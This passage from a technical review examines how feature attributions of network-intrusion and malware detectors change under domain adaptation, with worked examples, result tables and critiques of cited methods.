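| DoS, water → NMRI, gas | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| SMRI, water → MPCI, gas | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

These are large gains over a very low bar. Accuracy and F1 together imply that attacks made up between about a third and three fifths of each test. At such shares, a detector that flags everything would beat all five ordinary classifiers on F1 in three of the tests and at least match the best of them in the fourth. Wang's method beats it in all four. But Wang describes no adaptation for the other classifiers, so the comparison does not show that clustering and projection work better than simple rescaling. A separate experiment supports the clustering step, which raised accuracy by up to 26% on two of the tests. (Wang gives the largest accuracy gain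 over the ordinary classifiers as 49%, but no difference in the published table equals that. The largest is 55 percentage points.)

Two of the steps could go wrong unnoticed. Step 4 finds a partner for every target cluster, even one with no real counterpart, such as a maintenance routine that only the water system has. The direction of a principal component is also arbitrary, so software may return either the component or its negative. Reversing a component in one domain is harmless within that domain, but it changes the distances between the two domains' cluster centres and so can change which clusters match.

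Wang suggests that gas traffic is the better source because it includes pipeline pressure and controller settings, while water traffic mainly reflects the set water level. An analyst would want an explanation in terms of these measurements and settings, but the final classifier receives only coordinates in the shared space, and Wang computes no attributions.

### A packet rate that changes sign

Standardising each domain with its own mean and standard deviation, a simple form of domain adaptation, can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a linear attack detector gives standardised packet rate a weight of 1, and a flow has 300 packets per second. In the source domain, packet rate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so the standardised value is (300 − 100)/20 = +10. In the target domain, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 200, so the value is (300 − 1,000)/200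 = −3.5. With each domain's average flow as the baseline, these values are also the attributions, so the same packet rate is strong evidence of an attack in the source domain but evidence against one in the target domain.

Two things changed at once, the scaling and the baseline. The table separates them.

| | Compared with source average (100) | Compared with target average (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
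| Source scaling (divide by 20) | +10 | −35 |
| Target scaling (divide by 200) | +1 | −3.5 |

The sign depends only on the baseline, while the scaling changes the size by a factor of ten. Both +10 and −3.5 are correct, because 300 packets per second is very high for the source network and very low for the target. Whether a low rate should reassure an analyst depends on the attack. It is good evidence against a flood but not against slow data theft. (A sign can also change for a trivial reason. In the plots of Layeghy and Portmann, positive SHAP values point towards benign traffic, the opposite of the convention here.)

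Rescaling can also hide an attack that is already under way. Suppose a tenth of the target flows belong to a flood of 10,000 packets per second when the team computes the new mean and deviation. The mean rises to 1,900 and the deviation to about 2,700. A flood flow then gets an attribution of about 3, compared with 45 if the team had used clean traffic.

### Attributions behind a linear map

The same reasoning extends to methods that mix features. Let a linear map turn the raw features $x$ into shared features $z = Mx + c$, and let the detector be $f(z) = w^\top z + b$. Substituting the map into the detector gives

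$$f = w^\top(Mx + c) + b = (M^\top w)^\top x + \text{constant}$$

so the detector is still linear in the raw features, with weights $M^\top w$. Its interventional SHAP values follow from the formula for linear models:

$$\phi_j = \Bigl(\sum_k w_k M_{kj}\Bigr)\bigl(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j]\bigr)$$

The sum runs over the shared features, so a raw feature's attribution depends on every shared feature it feeds into and on the map from raw to shared features, which can differ between domains. Wang's method standardises the data and applies PCA separately in each domain, so one classifier has two sets of raw-feature weights, one for each domain.

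Suppose a classifier uses one shared feature, with a weight of 1. On the source network, this feature equals 0.6 times standardised packet rate plus 0.8 times standardised packet size. On the target network, it equals 0.8 times packet rate minus 0.6 times packet size. If a flow is one standard deviation above average on both, packet rate and packet size get attributions of 0.6 and 0.8 in the source, but 0.8 and −0.6 in the target. Large packets therefore count towards an attack in the source and against one in the target, although the classifier is the same.

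A team could avoid the map by attributing the score to the shared features directly, but an analyst can do little with "shared feature 3 contributed +2". These attributions are also partly arbitrary. Suppose two shared features both have the value 1 and the weight 1, with background averages of zero, so each has an attribution of 1. Rotating the shared space by 45 degrees gives the features the values $\sqrt{2}$ and 0 and the weights $\sqrt{2}$ and 0. The score is still 2, but the attributions are now 2 and 0. In Wang's objective, a rotation changes neither the distances between paired samples nor the size of the projection, so with a linear classifier both sets of attributions fit the objective equally well.

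Attributions to the raw features do not have this problem, because the rotation cancels out in $M^\top w$. If the encoder is a neural network, no single matrix $M$ exists, but one can still apply an explainer such as KernelSHAP to the encoder and classifier together. The explanation then lists features an analyst can look up. In Wang's case these would be water features for one system and gas features for the other, so the same shared evidence would appear under different names. DREAM instead ties some learned features to behaviours that analysts recognise, which requires behaviour labels.

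### Explaining one domain through another

An analyst who already knows how a detector works on one network might learn the second more easily from the differences. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, develop this idea for models that predict a number. They fit a linear explanation to the model's output in each domain and relate the two sets of weights by an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a vector:

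$$w_T = A\,w_O + b$$

Here $w_O$ and $w_T$ are the weights in the original and target domains. The form of the map depends on what has changed.

| Kind of shift | Map | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace (another group of cases) | Add a difference to each weight | 1,000 extra square feet add $63,000 to the price of a small house and $240,000 to that of a large one |
| Task (another quantity to predict) | Multiply each weight by a scale | Age has 1.6 times as much influence on the prediction of heart disease as on that of diabetes |
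| Attributes (other input features) | Multiply the weights by a matrix | Height and weight replace body mass index |

For attributes, the rule is $w_T = M^\top w_O$, where $M$ expresses the original features in terms of the target ones. This applies the formula for a detector behind a linear map to an explanation. Training fits the two explanations and the map jointly, and penalises changes so that most weights stay the same and a user has fewer differences to remember.

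Two experiments on health risks and air pollution tested the idea, one with 400 participants for task shifts and the other with 222 for attribute shifts. Participants estimated outputs for 20 cases from the two domains, then recalled the weights and how they were related. For the second domain, they got either no explanation, a separate one or the transferable one. The task experiment also had a group that kept seeing the original domain's explanation. An earlier study of a method called Incremental XAI had covered subspaces.

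For task shifts, participants with the transferable explanation estimated the second domain's outputs most accurately and best understood how the size of each weight differed. For attribute shifts, they did best on air pollution, but on health risk they were no more accurate in the second domain than participants with a separate explanation. Perceived ease of use did not differ significantly in either experiment. In a smaller study of attribute shifts, six of the eleven students who used the transferable version found its mapping matrix clear. Two others, who studied public administration and nursing, did not understand it.

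In the packet-rate example, such an explanation could show that each extra packet per second counts a tenth as much on the new network. It would also have to show that the average has risen from 100 to 1,000, because this rise causes the change of sign.

The evidence so far comes only from regression tasks outside security. These tasks had five or six attributes, while network detectors often use dozens and malware detectors thousands. Each pair of domains also came from a single dataset, so participants never faced a new population, as an analyst on a new network would. The derivation for attributes assumes that the average prediction is the same in both domains, which fails if one network has more attacks. Wang and colleagues also warn that spurious relations transfer. Because training fits both explanations together, a shortcut in one domain can distort the explanation of the other.

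### Training for explanations that agree

A developer can also change the model itself so that its attributions vary less between domains. Li, Qiao and colleagues (*Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, 2023) first measured the problem on photographs of wild animals from four camera locations, training on three and testing on the fourth. They explained the models with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that influence a network's output. To measure fidelity, they added the highlighted pixels to a blurred image in order of importance and recorded how quickly the score for the correct class rose. With ordinary training, fidelity was 0.778 at the training locations and 0.584 at the new one.

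Distributionally Robust Explanations pairs training samples that have the same label but come from different domains. It blends the two samples, for instance 30% of one and 70% of the other, and blends their explanations in the same proportions. One penalty grows with the difference between the blended explanation and the model's explanation of the blended sample. A second penalty grows with total attribution, because the model could otherwise reduce the first penalty by spreading attribution evenly over all features.

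At the new location, fidelity rose to 0.644 and accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.0%. The table shows a test on a different image collection that applied each penalty separately. Disagreement is the first penalty measured on the new domain, relative to ordinary training.

| Training | Disagreement | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.758 | 74.6% |
| Agreement penalty only | 0.909 | 0.756 | 78.1% |
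| Small-attribution penalty only | 0.364 | 0.698 | 71.2% |
| Both penalties | 0.773 | 0.772 | 80.2% |

The model with by far the most consistent explanations had the lowest fidelity and the lowest accuracy. It had no agreement penalty at all. Shrinking attributions probably brings them closer together whatever they describe. A rival method showed the same pattern on the animal photographs, with disagreement of 0.387 but fidelity of only 0.298. Agreement between domains is therefore no substitute for a fidelity test. (The disagreement figures need some caution, because the main results give 0.229 for the full method on this test, not 0.773.)

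The agreement penalty also fails to penalize a linear detector that relies entirely on a shortcut feature if the explainer is Gradient×Input. The explanation of a blended sample then always equals the blend of the two samples' explanations, so the penalty is zero for any weights. It can only affect models whose explanations change non-linearly between the two samples.

Applying this training to malware or traffic data would also raise a practical problem, because blended samples may not resemble real ones in the way that blended photographs still resemble photographs. A blend of two apps can have a value of 0.3 for a permission that a real app either requests or does not, and a blend of a TCP flow with a UDP flow does not fit any protocol.

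Other image methods apply the constraint differently. *Unsupervised Domain Attention Adaptation Network for Caricature Attribute Recognition* (2020) trains discriminators to align both the features and the attention maps of photographs and caricatures. *Cross-Domain Attribute Alignment with CLIP* (2025) uses Grad-CAM heatmaps to select which visual attributes to align. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes a loss that compares heatmaps for different predictions of the same image.

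A model can also learn to produce the desired attributions without much change in what it relies on to classify. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) examines text classifiers trained so that their attributions match the words people marked as important. It finds that some attribution techniques are easier to "hack" in this way than others. The classification loss rose as the explanation loss fell.

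### Malware detectors built on stable features

Malware researchers have mostly tried to stabilise the features a detector relies on, with time periods as the domains. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) does this for a linear detector. For each feature it computes T-stability, the feature's weight multiplied by its trend in malware:

$$\delta_j = w_j\, m_j$$

where $m_j$ is the slope of the feature's average value over successive periods. If SEND_SMS has a weight of 2 and its share among malicious apps falls by two percentage points a month, then $\delta_j = -0.04$, so this feature lowers the average malware score by 0.04 every month. With a fixed background, this is also the monthly change in the feature's average SHAP value over malware. Training that limits the influence of features with unstable contributions is therefore a form of attribution-constrained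 training, although its purpose is detection.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, a training method for neural networks, take a less direct route. They divide the training data into months and train in two stages. The first learns several reference points each for malware and benign apps, so that different families can form their own groups. The second adds a penalty for evidence whose strength varies between months:

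$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \left(\frac{\partial R^e(s)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=1}\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of months, and $R^e(s)$ is the loss in month $e$ after multiplying the model's output by $s$. If smaller outputs would reduce the loss in March and larger ones in April, the derivatives are far from zero, and training moves the model toward features that work equally well in both months.

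They trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones up to June 2025. The table gives the average monthly F1 for selected years, all with Drebin features.

| Test year | Linear detector | Linear with T-stability | Neural network | Neural network with TIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 | 0.859 | 0.928 |
| 2018 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.794 |
| 2021 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.689 | 0.717 |
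| 2025 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.616 | 0.654 |

TIF helps most in the first years. By 2021, the linear detector with T-stability performed almost as well, and its weights are much easier to explain. Much of TIF's early advantage came from grouping families, which alone raised F1 from 0.859 to 0.913 in 2015. The invariance penalty added another 0.015. From 2020 to 2022, a version without the grouping step in the second stage did better than the full method.

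Detectors with stable features also need fewer updates, so their explanations need renewing less often. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) retrain on samples that analysts label, because the F1 of a classifier trained on a year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Zheng and colleagues compared TIF with this method on data from 2015 to 2021, updating each detector whenever its F1 fell below 0.90. TIF needed 38 updates, compared with 65 for the earlier method. However, they used true labels to decide when to update, and a team would not have these in time.

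To check what TIF had learned, Zheng and colleagues multiplied each feature's Integrated Gradients importance by the difference between its frequency in malware and in benign apps. This difference is about 0.51 for SEND_SMS in the original Drebin data, for example. They report that the sum over all features was higher for TIF than for ordinary training and declined less over time. This shows that the attributions fell on features that still separated the classes. They did not replace the features and measure the effect on the output, so this does not test fidelity. A model with larger outputs would also score higher unless the importances are normalised.

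Invariant training may not automatically improve fidelity. TIF's penalty adapts invariant risk minimisation, which Li and colleagues included in their animal tests. At the new location, invariant risk minimisation had a fidelity of 0.520, compared with 0.584 for ordinary training.

It is also unclear whether the explanations are semantically correct. According to Zheng and colleagues, TIF emphasises network connection checks and responses to user activity, while ordinary training emphasises specific API calls. For two families of advertising malware, they list internet access and the permission to keep the phone awake among the stable features. Many harmless apps have these features too. A feature can remain useful for ten years because it is general, but an analyst may learn less from it than from an API call that only one family uses.

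### When the domains really differ

Li and colleagues assume that the most discriminative features should be the same everywhere. This is plausible for animals, since a coyote looks much the same at every camera. In security, however, whether behaviour is malicious can depend on local rules. One company may forbid remote-desktop connections from outside, so nearly every one is an attack, while hundreds of employees at another use them daily. The explanations for the two networks should therefore differ.

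A small model shows what forced agreement does here. Suppose the best weight for a remote-desktop connection is 4 on the first network and 0 on the second. Training minimises the squared distance of each weight from its best value, plus $\lambda$ times the squared difference between the two weights. The difference then shrinks from 4 to

$$\frac{4}{1+2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the weights are 2.67 and 1.33, and with $\lambda = 10$ they are 2.10 and 1.90. The explanations look similar and describe the model correctly, but the detector undervalues real evidence on the first network and treats ordinary work as suspicious on the second. A fidelity test would not detect this fault, because it lies in the model. Only detection results for each network, or an analyst who knows the local rules, would reveal it.

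A partial answer is to require agreement between domains only where there is a reason to expect it. The handshake flags of a TCP flood should mean much the same on any network, while ports, traffic volumes and remote access could keep separate weights in each domain. Someone has to list the features that should agree and revise the list as attacks change. Selecting features automatically because their attributions already look alike would take less work, but it would also select a shortcut that occurs in both domains.

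No study appears to have measured the fidelity of a security detector's explanations before and after adapting it to another network. *XAI-SOH-FL* (2026) comes close, describing an intrusion detector that several sites train together without pooling their traffic, but it computes SHAP values only for the final adapted model. It notes that feature importance in a combined model may not reflect the data at each site. Ozechi's fraud study compared explanations of original and updated detectors, but it examined change over time and updated the detectors by retraining, without aligning features.

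A team could easily make this measurement by running the usual replacement test on the same target alerts with the original and the adapted detector, each with its own random-feature control. The altered inputs would have to pass through the whole pipeline, including any scaling or encoder. Suppose replacing the top five features lowers the score by 0.30 before adaptation and 0.36 afterwards, while replacing five random features lowers it by 0.10 and 0.18. The drop for the top features is larger after adaptation, but its ratio to the random drop has fallen from 3 to 2, so the adapted detector's explanations would be worse at identifying the features that matter.
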